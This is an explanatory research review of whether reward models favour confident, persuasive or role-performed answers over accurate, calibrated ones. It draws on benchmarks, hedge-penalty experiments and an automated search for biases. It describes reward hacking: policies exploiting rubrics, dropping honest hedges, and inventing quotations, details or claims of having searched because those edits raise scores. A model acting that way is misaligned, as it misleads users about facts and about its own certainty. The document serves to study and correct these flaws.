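# Whether reward models prefer persuasive role performance to accurate, calibrated answers

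## What reward models score and what an assigned role asks for

A reward model is a learned scorer that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers use this score in place of human judgement when they train a language model or rank its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), its best-known use, people compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and another language model, the policy, is then trained to produce answers that score highly.

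Many prompts also assign the policy a role, such as a cardiologist, a debater, or Sherlock Holmes. Performing a role well is different from answering truthfully, but a reward model that returns a single score has to combine the two. Some critics of RLHF suspect that a confident, well-argued answer in the assigned voice outscores an accurate one that states its uncertainty honestly. Testing this requires knowing what the score measures and what the role permits.

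### From comparisons to a score

The training data for a reward model consist of pairs. An annotator, human or machine, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The usual way to turn these picks into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, builds on the assumption that every answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect it noisily. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

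$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$, the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give 50%. For a gap of 1.5 points, $e^{-1.5}$ is about 0.22, and 1/1.22 is about 0.82, so the model predicts that annotators would choose A about 82% of the time. A gap of 3 points gives 95%.

Training the reward model minimizes the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all pairs. For a single pair, the loss is 0.20 if the response the annotator chose scores 1.5 points above the rejected one, and 1.70 if it scores 1.5 points below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

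That loss has no term for truth, which affects training only through the annotators' choices. If annotators check facts and reject false answers, training encourages the reward model to detect signs of falsehood. If they skim and choose whatever sounds better, the model learns to score answers by how good they sound. Lambert also describes outcome reward models, which learn from labels that mark each answer as correct or incorrect. Developers use these for reasoning-heavy tasks such as mathematics, where answer keys exist, but most role prompts don't have one.

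The formula uses only differences between scores, and annotators compare answers to one prompt at a time. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose an answer scores 2.0 on its own and 3.0 once the prompt begins "You are a cardiologist". The rise doesn't show that the reward model rewards the role, because training doesn't determine how scores under one prompt relate to scores under another. A sound test compares two answers under the same prompt.

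*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the Bradley–Terry assumptions, including that a single scalar determines preferences and that annotators don't differ systematically, and says these assumptions often fail in practice. One annotator may prefer accurate answers and another engaging ones. The fitted score merges their choices and so determines how much persuasiveness can make up for lower accuracy, though nobody may have chosen that tradeoff.

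### Trained reward models, LLM judges and rubrics

Two other kinds of scorer do much the same job as a reward model. One is the LLM judge, a general language model prompted to score or compare answers, with no special training on comparisons. Lambert reprints the judge prompt from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, which lists "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" as factors to consider and leaves their weighting to the judge. Accuracy is one of six factors, and another is level of detail, which an answer can supply by making things up.

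Rubric rewards make the weighing explicit, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses this to distinguish rubrics from ordinary judging. In the version that *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) describes, a language-model verifier marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last criteria scores 7/10. The criteria still have to include the relevant facts. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) reports that one method, Rubrics as Rewards, draws its criteria from the question and a reference answer. Many open-ended prompts, however, have no reference answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also warns that policies can exploit incomplete rubrics, so a higher rubric score need not mean a better answer.

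Developers can use all three kinds of scorer both to train a policy and to rank its answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, the scorer rates it, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable, while a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. In rejection sampling, developers generate perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt and fine-tune the policy on those with the highest scores. Best-of-n selection also samples several answers, but it returns the highest-scoring one to the user without changing the policy.

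LLM judges are also used as cheap annotators. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs about a dollar or more and one AI comparison under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, while AI data have low noise and high bias. If a judge favors confident-sounding prose, that bias will recur across the pairs it labels, and a reward model trained on those pairs will learn to score such prose higher.

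### Four requests that share the word "role"

An answer is accurate if its checkable claims are true. Calibration is how closely a speaker's stated confidence matches how often the speaker is right, so it applies to a set of answers rather than a single one. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 50 trivia questions with an internal confidence of 70% and gets 35 right. Its internal confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it words every answer as "The answer is X", so a reader who trusts that wording is wrong 30% of the time.

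Readers see only the wording of an answer, so the wording has to be calibrated. Two standard measures show how it compares with the internal numbers. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. It is zero for the internal numbers and 0.30 for the flat wording, if readers take a flat assertion as certainty. The Brier score averages the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It is 0.21 for the internal numbers and 0.30 for the flat wording.

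How much of this a role prompt requires depends on the role. The fact that antibiotics don't cure the common cold can serve as an example. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics act on bacteria.

Suppose a novelist asks for a stubborn grandmother who insists on penicillin for every cold. She may be confidently wrong about medicine, because readers take the words as hers and not as advice. Her confidence should suit her temperament and needn't match the evidence. Whether she fits the story can still be checked. For example, if her profile says she is a retired nurse from Leeds, she can't have spent her working life at sea. If the novelist steps outside the story and asks whether penicillin would really have worked, the answer should be accurate and calibrated.

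A patient writes, "You are an experienced GP. Should I take antibiotics for my cold?" An expert persona like this one does not excuse any inaccuracy or overconfidence. The patient wants what a GP knows, and every medical claim can be checked. The answer has to be no, and the wording has to show where the evidence is uncertain. The role may change the vocabulary and which point comes first.

Scorers don't always reflect this. Lambert reprints a published rubric for a prompt that casts the model as a museum curator and asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Five of its ten criteria are "hard rules", one of which requires the response to convey intrigue and mystery. Accuracy appears only once, in one of the softer "principles", which also covers organisation and coherence. No criterion mentions whether the artefacts exist, so an intriguing description of five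 invented ones could meet every hard rule.

A student assigned to argue in a debate that doctors should prescribe antibiotics more readily may dwell on bacterial infections that doctors missed and leave out antibiotic resistance, because the assignment fixes the conclusion. The student still can't invent a trial or claim that antibiotics kill cold viruses. Each claim has to be accurate, but the speech doesn't have to be balanced. The student can also sound fully convinced of the motion without misleading the audience, who know that the side was assigned, but presenting a shaky pilot study as settled proof would mislead them.

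The last case is the user's own viewpoint. A woman writes that antibiotics have always cleared up her colds and asks why they work so well. Her prompt doesn't look like a script, and there is no audience to discount the answer as a performance. Her priorities, such as preferring to take a pill over losing a day's work, aren't true or false, so an answer can take them as given. But her belief about colds is false, and the answer should be as confident as it would be for a user who believed the opposite. If she asks for a letter to a newspaper in her own voice, the debater's rules fit better.

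### The comparison that tests the question

Crossing correctness with persuasiveness gives four kinds of answer. For the patient's question to the GP they might look like this:

| | Plain | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "No. Colds are viral, so antibiotics won't help." | "No. Antibiotics attack structures that bacteria have and viruses lack, so a course would bring you side effects and nothing else." |
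| Wrong | "Yes, antibiotics can clear up a cold." | "Yes. In my practice a five-day course stops most colds by day two, before the infection settles on the chest." |

An answer can be correct or wrong and persuasive or plain, which gives four kinds of answer and six possible pairings. Only the ranking of a correct plain answer against a wrong persuasive one shows whether a scorer gives more weight to correctness or persuasiveness. For example, if one scorer adds 1.5 points for correctness and 1 for persuasiveness, and another adds 1 for correctness and 1.5 for persuasiveness, they agree on the other five rankings. Both rank the correct persuasive answer above the wrong plain one, correct above wrong when delivery is equal, and persuasive above plain when correctness is equal. But when the correct plain answer is paired with the wrong persuasive one, the first scorer gives the correct answer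 a half-point lead, a predicted preference of 62%, and the second gives the same lead to the wrong answer.

In the example, the two bonuses simply add up, but in practice they may not. Invented detail can make an error harder to spot, in which case the bonus for correctness shrinks as the prose improves. Measuring the two tendencies separately would then poorly predict the result of a direct comparison, so the direct comparison is still necessary.

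*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether style, rather than persuasion, leads reward models to prefer incorrect answers. It presents correct and incorrect answers in three forms: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Its "hard accuracy" measures how often a reward model scores the correct answer higher when the incorrect one has the richer style. Skywork-Reward, then among the strongest reward models, scored 46.6%, below the 50% expected from random choice.

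One of their examples gives rewards from another model. A correct sentence describing Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition scored 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it false, scored 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66. If those rewards follow the Bradley–Terry formula, its lead of 0.18 over the correct sentence is a weak preference of about 54%. But best-of-n selection picks the highest score regardless of the margin, so it would return the longer false sentence every time these three were the candidates.

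This is evidence about length and formatting. None of the prompts tests an assigned role, and nobody measured whether the longer answers convinced anyone. The benchmark also pools factual chat with code, mathematics and safety, and in the safety part the "correct" answer can be a refusal.

### The hypothesis and two rivals

The hypothesis is that when performing a role well conflicts with being accurate, reward models often score a persuasive wrong answer above an accurate one. DeVilling argues for a strong form of this hypothesis on philosophical rather than experimental grounds, claiming that RLHF produces "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient" because raters reward fluency and mark down admissions of doubt.

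Correctness, in the broad sense used by Liu and colleagues' benchmark, clearly carries some weight in reward model scores. A scorer indifferent to correctness would average 50% on the benchmark, because any style advantage that helps the correct answer in one pairing hurts it in the mirror-image pairing. A Skywork-Reward model averaged 70.1%. How much weight correctness carries against persuasion is still in dispute.

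One rival view is that the bias is small and can be corrected by adding enough training pairs in which a correct plain answer beats a wrong polished one, because the loss function will then widen the score gap in favor of the correct answer. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that, across reward models, scores on its benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with results on other tasks when the same models did best-of-n selection. The correlation was strongest for the factuality questions. Better detection of errors therefore seems to lead to better choices, though the benchmark doesn't set errors against persuasive delivery. But somebody must first know which answer in each new pair is wrong, and annotators are most likely to miss persuasive errors. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether reliable labels are affordable.

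On the other rival view, reward models do give credit for performance, but this is not always a fault. Lambert contrasts choosing between two poems about an optimistic goldfish with naming the president of the United States, which has a right answer. Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, extend the point to prompts such as "You are Harry Potter". They argue that narrative coherence, emotional tone and engagement have no objective ground truth, and they encouraged their annotators to favour naturalness, vividness and fidelity to the character. This is surely right for the stubborn grandmother, since a scorer that marked her down for her views on penicillin would be faulty. It is partly right for the debater, whose task includes persuading. It doesn't justify rewarding performance over accuracy in the GP's answer, or in an answer that agrees with a user about her cold,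 so results from character role-play, in either direction, can't be applied to those prompts without a separate test.

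## The same answer stated confidently or with doubt

Confidence is the easiest part of a persuasive performance to test because researchers can change it without changing the claim. "It's Nouakchott" and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" give the same capital for Mauritania, so if a reward model scores them differently, the difference comes from the wording. Three groups of researchers have run versions of this comparison. They used ordinary questions with no assigned role, so the results concern confidence alone, and nobody has shown that they hold when the prompt asks the model to answer as a cardiologist or a debater.

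### Hedges and boosters

The oldest of the three experiments, in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), used a small reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. The model scored responses to questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", with each response containing only an opening phrase. The phrases were plain statements, strengtheners ("I'm certain it's") or weakeners, meaning hedges ("I think it's"). Plain statements received a mean reward of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners -1.86.

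The reward model scored hedged phrases 5.9 points below plain ones. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means a predicted preference of more than 99% for the plain phrase. But strengtheners also scored 3.2 points below plain statements, so the model wasn't simply rewarding more confidence. People in the same study already read plain wording as confident. When they had to choose between relying on an AI system's answer and looking it up later, they relied on it 86% of the time after a plain opening, 89% after a strengthener and 10% after a hedge.

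The responses in this test ended before giving an answer, so none could be right or wrong. We therefore can't use the test to compare how hedging and errors affect a reward model's score.

Zhou and colleagues also searched the comparison data behind the reward model. Annotators disliked weakeners (hedges), which appeared in 5.02% of the texts they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. They didn't favor strengtheners either, which appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones.

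Annotators disliked hedges only mildly. Each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, so these figures imply that they chose about 47% of the texts that contained a hedge. That preference seems far too weak to produce a gap of almost six points. Training may have exaggerated it, or the gap may look large because the test removed everything except the opening phrase, whereas real answers differ in many ways at once.

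### Confidence scores on identical answers

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used complete answers from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Each RewardBench prompt comes with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") response. They added an instruction to state confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, then attached a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the responses. They treated scores from 7 to 10 as high and scores from 0 to 3 as low.

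The main test compared two copies of the same response, one with a high confidence score and one with a low one. ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, consistently gave more reward to the high-confidence copy, whether the response was the chosen or the rejected one. So did Tulu-2-DPO, a policy trained directly on comparisons, whose probabilities can also serve as reward scores. Leng and colleagues then gave the chosen response a low confidence score and the rejected response a high one. Both models picked the rejected response much more often than they had without confidence scores.

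To repair the bias, they fine-tuned an existing reward model on four versions of each pair. With $y_c$ for the chosen response, $y_r$ for the rejected one, and $h$ and $l$ for high and low confidence, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(y_c, h) - R(y_c, l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(R(y_r, l) - R(y_r, h)\big)$$

The loss falls when the reward model scores the chosen response higher with high confidence than with low confidence, and the rejected response higher with low confidence than with high. If high confidence adds one point to both responses, the loss is 0.31 + 1.31 ≈ 1.63, which is worse than the 1.39 for a model that ignores confidence. If high confidence adds one point to the chosen response and subtracts one from the rejected response, the loss drops to 0.63.

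The fine-tuning switched a Llama-3 reward model from preferring high confidence on rejected responses to preferring low confidence, while hardly changing its choices between the original answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a Llama-3 policy trained against the fine-tuned reward model had an expected calibration error 6.44 points lower and accuracy 2.73 points higher than a policy from standard training.

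They also tried leaving the reward model alone and correcting its output during training. This method scores the answer with the confidence line removed, then adds

$$2 \times (\text{score} - \text{running average}) \times (\text{confidence} - 0.5)$$

where confidence runs from 0 to 1. An answer one point above the average gains 0.8 for claiming 90% confidence, and an answer one point below loses 0.8 for the same claim.

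Neither method needs an answer key, which saves the expense of making one. But a chosen or high-reward answer isn't necessarily correct. If annotators chose a persuasive wrong answer, the repaired reward model learns to score that answer even higher when it is stated with certainty. Leng and colleagues kept only pairs with a wide gap between the two responses' scores. This removes close calls, but not errors that annotators or scorers consistently favor.

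### A hedged correct answer against a flat wrong one

The most recent experiment, in *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), adds an answer key. It tested five reward models. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when the paper was written, three others were close to the top, and the fifth was the OpenAssistant model from 2023. The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K-MC (multiple-choice school mathematics), MMLU (academic subjects), PlausibleQA (general knowledge with believable wrong options) and BigBench (mixed reasoning tasks).

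Each answer came in two wordings. The flat version read "The answer is" followed by the answer, and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Writing C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for added uncertainty, they required a reward model that can do the task to satisfy

$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I)$$

A reward model should score directly stated answers highest when they are correct and lowest when they are wrong. Hedging should never make a correct answer score below a wrong one.

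All five models broke this ordering by generally scoring a confident wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge. On school mathematics, the leading Skywork model scored the hedged wrong answer higher in only 0.7% of cases.

Hedging the correct answer also lowered the models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the four newer ones. For the leading model it was 27.1, which implies a fall from about 73% to about 46%. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the unhedged wrong answer outscored the hedged correct one more than half the time.

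This test is close to the decisive comparison between a correct plain answer and a wrong persuasive one, except that the only persuasive feature here is unhedged wording. One short phrase was often enough to reverse the ranking, which is good evidence for the confidence part of the hypothesis, at least for questions with short, checkable answers.

The OpenAssistant model had a gap of almost six points on unfinished phrases in the 2024 experiment, but the smallest penalty on whole answers. A large gap on phrases therefore doesn't necessarily mean a large penalty on whole answers. However, the model's accuracy on the whole-answer tasks was already close to chance, so it had less accuracy to lose.

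In a separate test, Fein and colleagues used labels instead of hedges. They attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the correct answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. They then checked whether the model preferred higher confidence on the questions it ranked correctly. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match in rank order and 0 for no relationship, ranged from 0.001 for the OpenAssistant model to 0.350 for the leading model, from Skywork. The Skywork model therefore prefers more confidence on questions it can answer, but the tendency is weak.

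### Removing the hedge from the activations

A reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, its activations, and computes the score from them. Fein and colleagues averaged the final activations for hedged answers, averaged those for flat answers, and took the difference. The result is a direction $p$, scaled to length 1, along which hedged and flat answers differ. For any new answer with activations $h$, they subtracted the part that lies along this direction:

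$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this removes that part completely. In a toy model with two activations, the first tracks hedging and the score is their sum. An unhedged answer at (2, 5) scores 7, and its hedged version at (-1, 5) scores 4. Setting the first activation to zero gives both a score of 5.

Real models have thousands of activations, and a bias could spread across many directions. This one mostly doesn't. After the researchers removed a single direction, a simple classifier that had separated hedged from flat answers well fell to near chance. The average hedge penalty shrank to between -3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the model. These are the results for the Skywork leader, in percent, before and after the repair:

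| | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged correct answer beats flat wrong answer | 26.5 → 68.1 | 46.3 → 73.0 | 66.8 → 81.1 | 43.0 → 66.5 |
| Hedged wrong answer beats flat wrong answer | 0.7 → 60.2 | 2.4 → 47.1 | 8.3 → 76.0 | 10.0 → 55.7 |
| Flat correct answer beats hedged correct answer, where the model ranks the flat answers correctly | 100.0 → 59.9 | 99.7 → 65.4 | 98.8 → 74.3 | 93.1 → 58.6 |
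| Flat correct answer beats hedged correct answer, where the model ranks the flat answers wrongly | 100.0 → 50.8 | 98.6 → 33.7 | 87.2 → 23.1 | 91.4 → 47.3 |

The repair has drawbacks. On mathematics questions that the leader ranks correctly, the repaired model scores the hedged version of the correct answer above the confident version about 40% of the time. A policy trained against it could learn to add needless doubt to correct answers. On MMLU, the repaired model still scores the confident wrong answer above the hedged wrong answer slightly more often than the reverse.

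The version for confidence labels is more fragile. At full strength, it raised the correlation for the larger Skywork–Qwen model from 0.182 to 0.386 but cut the leading model's from 0.350 to 0.129. Half strength left the leading model's correlation unchanged. At one and a half times full strength, the correlation fell to almost zero for the four newer models and stayed close to zero for the OpenAssistant model. A developer would have to tune the strength for each reward model, using questions with known answers. The method also fails on the tendency to reward agreement with the user, because removing that direction reduces both useful and harmful agreement.

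### A hedge as evidence of error

A reward model that penalizes hedges may be using real information, because speakers tend to hedge when they are less likely to be right. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern when they put four-option MMLU questions to nine language models from 2023. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with weakeners 32%.

Suppose unhedged answers are right 80% of the time and hedged ones 50%. A scorer with no other information should then choose the unhedged answer.

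Now let the scorer judge the content too. It sees one hedged and one unhedged answer, exactly one of which is right, and on content alone it favours the hedged one by $K$ to 1. If the wording and the content are independent sources of evidence, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds that the hedged answer is right} = K \times \frac{1}{4}$$

With $K = 2$, the odds are 1 to 2 and the scorer should switch to the unhedged answer. With $K = 99$, the odds are about 25 to 1 and the hedge should not change the choice. The break-even point is $K = 4$, which corresponds to 80% confidence from content alone. On this account, a hedge may overturn a ranking when the evidence from content is weak, but not when it is strong.

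The last two rows of the table divide the questions by whether the reward model could rank the flat answers correctly. Before the repair, the leader preferred the flat wording of the correct answer in 93 to 100% of the questions it ranked correctly and 87 to 100% of those it ranked wrongly. The preference was almost the same in both groups, as a fixed penalty on the phrase would produce.

But this doesn't refute the charitable explanation. A hedge is at least weak evidence that an answer is wrong, so a perfect Bayesian scorer would also prefer the unhedged wording in both groups. The two explanations differ on how large the penalty for hedging is, and win rates show only which wording scored higher, not by how much.

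Removing the hedge direction is a better test of whether the models were using hedges to catch errors. If they were, the repair should have made them worse at telling good answers from bad ones, but their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before and after. On PlausibleQA, the leading model now preferred the unhedged wording for 74% of the questions it ranked correctly and only 23% of those it ranked wrongly, a difference that the hedging penalty had hidden.

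The repair changed the preferred answer in only 257 cases on RewardBench 2 across all five models, so a small loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed. Even so, the two results together suggest that most of the penalty depends on the phrase itself and does little to detect errors. The models may still have learned the penalty because hedges are linked to errors.

A scorer that only estimates the chance of being correct also can't meet the full ordering that Fein and colleagues require. It would never score a hedged error above the same error stated confidently, because a hedge is evidence that an answer is wrong. To prefer the hedged error, a scorer must reward honesty as well as accuracy.

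Honesty about doubt matters more when the score is used for training, because the policy can avoid a penalty on hedges by dropping them. Suppose the policy in the example hedges half its answers, and 50% of the hedged answers are right, compared with 80% of the others. Penalising hedges makes sense for ranking a fixed set of these answers, since the hedged ones are less often right. If the policy learns to drop its hedges, 65% of its answers are still right, but readers can no longer tell which ones are more reliable.

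### Whether readers want certainty

The 2024 annotation data weakly support DeVilling's claim that raters mark down answers that admit doubt. A newer study of human readers complicates the related claim that raters reward fluency.

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, asked 98 people to judge whether 40 claims were true. Participants could request advice, which the researchers had written in eight styles. Each style was used for five claims. The "Oracle" style gave the key fact directly. "Alternative Framing" gave related but distracting detail, modeled on a red herring. "Interpretive Alternative" raised other possible readings and asked questions about them.

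Oracle, the style that gave a direct verdict, finished in the middle of the preference ranking, which suggests that people didn't simply want a direct verdict. They preferred Alternative Framing to every other style, although its accuracy gain of about 10 percentage points wasn't statistically significant. Interpretive Alternative was among the least popular, and one participant complained that it made them "second guess". Participants' confidence rose after advice in every style, including those that didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

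It is unclear which style helped most, because Sabouri and colleagues name a step-by-step style, with a gain of about 22 points, in one passage and Oracle in another. Both styles produced significant gains, but neither was the favourite.

This fits the annotators' tendency to dislike doubt without liking extra emphasis. It also suggests that context and ease of reading may attract people more than certainty does. But the study is weak evidence about reward models. Each claim appeared in only one style, so a style could have ranked higher because its claims were easier or more interesting. No style simply added a hedge to an otherwise identical answer, and nobody trained a reward model on the participants' choices.

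The answers people prefer can also differ from the ones that help them. Zhou and colleagues ran a trivia game in which players gained a point for relying on a correct answer from an AI assistant, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking it up. When the assistant hedged only its wrong answers, players made the right decision 97% of the time. In another version, the assistant sounded certain about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Players relied on those answers 73% of the time, and their accuracy reached only 86% in later rounds, when the assistant's wording was reliable again. Accuracy recovered to 98% among players who had instead seen five correct answers hedged unnecessarily. The harm from false confidence lasted longer than the harm from unnecessary doubt, though each group had only 25 recruits.

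### Rewarding confidence on purpose

Some developers want a reward model to penalise doubt. A small model can guess the right answer to a physics problem without coherent reasoning, and a reward that checks only the final answer gives the guess full credit. He, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, therefore built a reward model for science and mathematics that penalises both wrong answers and correct answers given with low confidence. They report that it beat several leading open-source reward models across a range of benchmarks, and they also tested it in best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. *ConfClip* (2025) similarly combines checked correctness with the policy's own confidence, partly because a right-or-wrong signal carries little information about the reasoning.

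This is compatible with the ordering that Fein and colleagues set out, since a direct correct answer should earn at least as much as a hedged one. The disagreement is about errors. *Beyond Binary Rewards* argues that rewarding only correctness doesn't penalise guessing, and often damages calibration and produces more wrong answers in other domains. It proposes adding a calibration term to the reward, drawing on the theory of proper scoring rules.

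The way a reward scores errors affects whether a policy gains by sounding confident. Suppose a confident correct answer earns 1, a hedged correct answer earns 0.5, and any wrong answer earns 0. A policy with a 60% chance of being right expects 0.6 if it sounds confident and 0.3 if it hedges. Confidence scores higher at any chance above zero, so a rule meant to discourage guessing rewards bluffing. If a confident error loses 1 point instead, the same policy expects 0.2 from confidence and 0.3 from hedging. Confidence then scores higher only when the chance of being right is above two thirds.

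## Answers rewritten with invented detail, jargon or undisclosed reasons

Like confident wording, precise details, technical vocabulary and a tidy line of reasoning can make an answer more convincing, but they change its content as well as its tone. The experiments below tested whether these features raise an answer's score. None of them assigned the model a role, so they tested features of a persuasive performance without testing the effect of the role itself.

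### Counterfactual pairs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a reward model favors answers that contain quotations. She collects a few thousand answers and finds that those with quotations score 3 points higher on average. But a larger language model may have written most of the answers with quotations, and its answers may be better in other ways.

A counterfactual pair avoids this problem. She scores an answer, adds a quotation without changing anything else, and scores it again. If the score rises from 4 to 5, and the same edit raises a weaker answer from 1 to 2, the quotation adds one point and the other two points came from something else.

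Researchers can add a hedge with a fixed phrase, but a quotation or an invented detail has to fit the surrounding answer. They therefore use a language model to make these edits, and the result depends on how well the model preserves the rest of the answer.

### An automated search for biases

Most tests of reward models start from a bias that someone already suspects. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) instead had language models propose possible biases. They tested Skywork-V2-8B, apparently the same top-ranked model that Fein and colleagues tested for its penalty on hedges.

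The researchers began with 20 handwritten topics, such as how-to guides, medical advice and questions about plausible events that never happened. Language models turned each topic into a set of user prompts. Six open models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, answered the prompts, and Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers.

Another language model then compared several answers to the same prompt and proposed features that distinguished the high-scoring ones. Wang and colleagues reversed the scores given to this model so that it would identify faults in answers that had in fact scored well.

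GPT-5-mini next edited answers to add each proposed feature, with instructions to change as little as possible. The unedited answers usually lacked the feature already, so they served as the other half of each pair. Two numbers summarized the result for a feature $A$:

$$R(A) = \text{average of } \big[\,r(\text{answer with } A) - r(\text{answer without } A)\,\big]$$

$$J(A) = \text{share of pairs in which the judge prefers the answer with } A$$

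The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger general model. A feature counted as a candidate bias if $R(A)$ was above zero and $J(A)$ was below one half. The researchers kept the most promising features, had a language model write variations on them, and repeated the cycle.

One chain of variations began with a typo in a sampled answer and moved from spelling errors to doubled words, then extra spaces, and finally triple spaces between words. Skywork-V2-8B rewarded the triple spaces, but the judge almost always rejected them.

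A search that tries hundreds of features will turn up some by luck. Wang and colleagues therefore checked the survivors on new prompts with three different rewriting models, removed any that people wouldn't find undesirable, and tested the remaining 17 on a final set of unseen prompts. Ten passed, meaning that the reward model significantly favored the feature and the judge significantly disfavored it. These are seven of the 17, with the range across the three rewriters:

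| Feature added | Topic of the prompts | Change in reward | Judge prefers the edited answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% | Passed |
| Claim to have run a search, with findings | Made-up events | +0.19 to +2.68 | 34–56% | Failed both tests |
| "What would change my view" sentence | Political opinions | +1.71 to +3.08 | 33–59% | Judge undecided |
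| Opening claim to be objective and unbiased | Political opinions | +1.16 to +1.33 | 36–41% | Passed |
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% | Passed |
| Technical terms explained in brackets | The model's consciousness | +1.47 to +2.16 | 26–39% | Passed |
| Vocabulary from cognitive psychology | The model's consciousness | +0.24 to +2.22 | 21–29% | Reward gain not significant |

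Triple spaces received about as much reward as a fabricated quotation, even though they don't persuade anyone. A reward model can evidently have biases that it didn't learn from what convinces people, so a high score for a persuasive feature doesn't by itself show that the feature was rewarded for being persuasive.

### Invented details about events that never happened

One prompt asked whether a software patch had secretly let Elden Ring players on PlayStation and PC play together. In the original answer, the assistant said it couldn't verify this. The edited answer included a quotation that the rewriting model had made up, "No crossplay changes," and attributed it to FromSoftware, the game's developer. Edits of this kind raised the reward by more than a point.

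Wang and colleagues suspected that the reward model favored fabrication more broadly, so they wrote a more general feature by hand. The feature was the addition of specific false details about the fictitious event, subtle enough not to look obviously wrong. The rewriters had to preserve the answer's length and tone, and refusals had to remain refusals. Adding the details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size corresponds to a predicted preference of about 93% for the answer with the invented details. The judge preferred the answers with invented details only 15.6% of the time.

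This is stronger evidence about accuracy than most results of its kind because it doesn't rely on the judge to decide what is true. The added details must be false, since the event never happened and the rewriter was told to invent them.

At least some pairs may still compare a false answer with one that contains more falsehoods, rather than a correct plain answer with a wrong persuasive one. Some of the original answers came from very small models, which may have treated the made-up event as real, and the rewriters were told to leave existing mistakes in place.

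Part of the gain may also come from giving a fuller answer. Many of the original answers in the published examples are short refusals, and almost any relevant addition might improve their scores. The Elden Ring answer grew from 13 words to 19. On prompts about conspiracy theories, adding a suggestion to speak to a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress raised the reward by 2.46 to 3.20 points, depending on the rewriter. That addition contains no false claim, yet it raised the reward about as much as the invented details did, or more. The prompts differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they leave open whether Skywork-V2-8B rewarded the fabrication itself or rewarded a fuller answer without penalizing the fabrication.

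During training, a policy that gets more reward for inventing a detail than for admitting that it has none will tend to invent details, whatever the reason for the higher reward. Wang and colleagues speculate that this may be one reason RLHF makes language models more convincing, but only training experiments can settle the question.

The evidence doesn't support a general reward for falsely claiming to have searched. GPT-5-mini's edits adding this claim raised the reward by 2.68 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5's edits, made under the same instruction, raised it by 0.19, which is within the margin of error. The three rewriters presumably reported different findings from their invented searches, or phrased them differently. Because GPT-5-mini did all the editing during the search for features that raise the reward, a feature that works only in its phrasing could advance far before another rewriter's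 edits revealed the problem.

### Humility can raise the score too

When users asked for opinions on political events or figures, adding a sentence about what would change the answerer's view raised the reward by 1.71 to 3.08 points. The judge had no consistent preference, so this isn't a bias by the study's definition, but it complicates the idea that reward models simply favor certainty.

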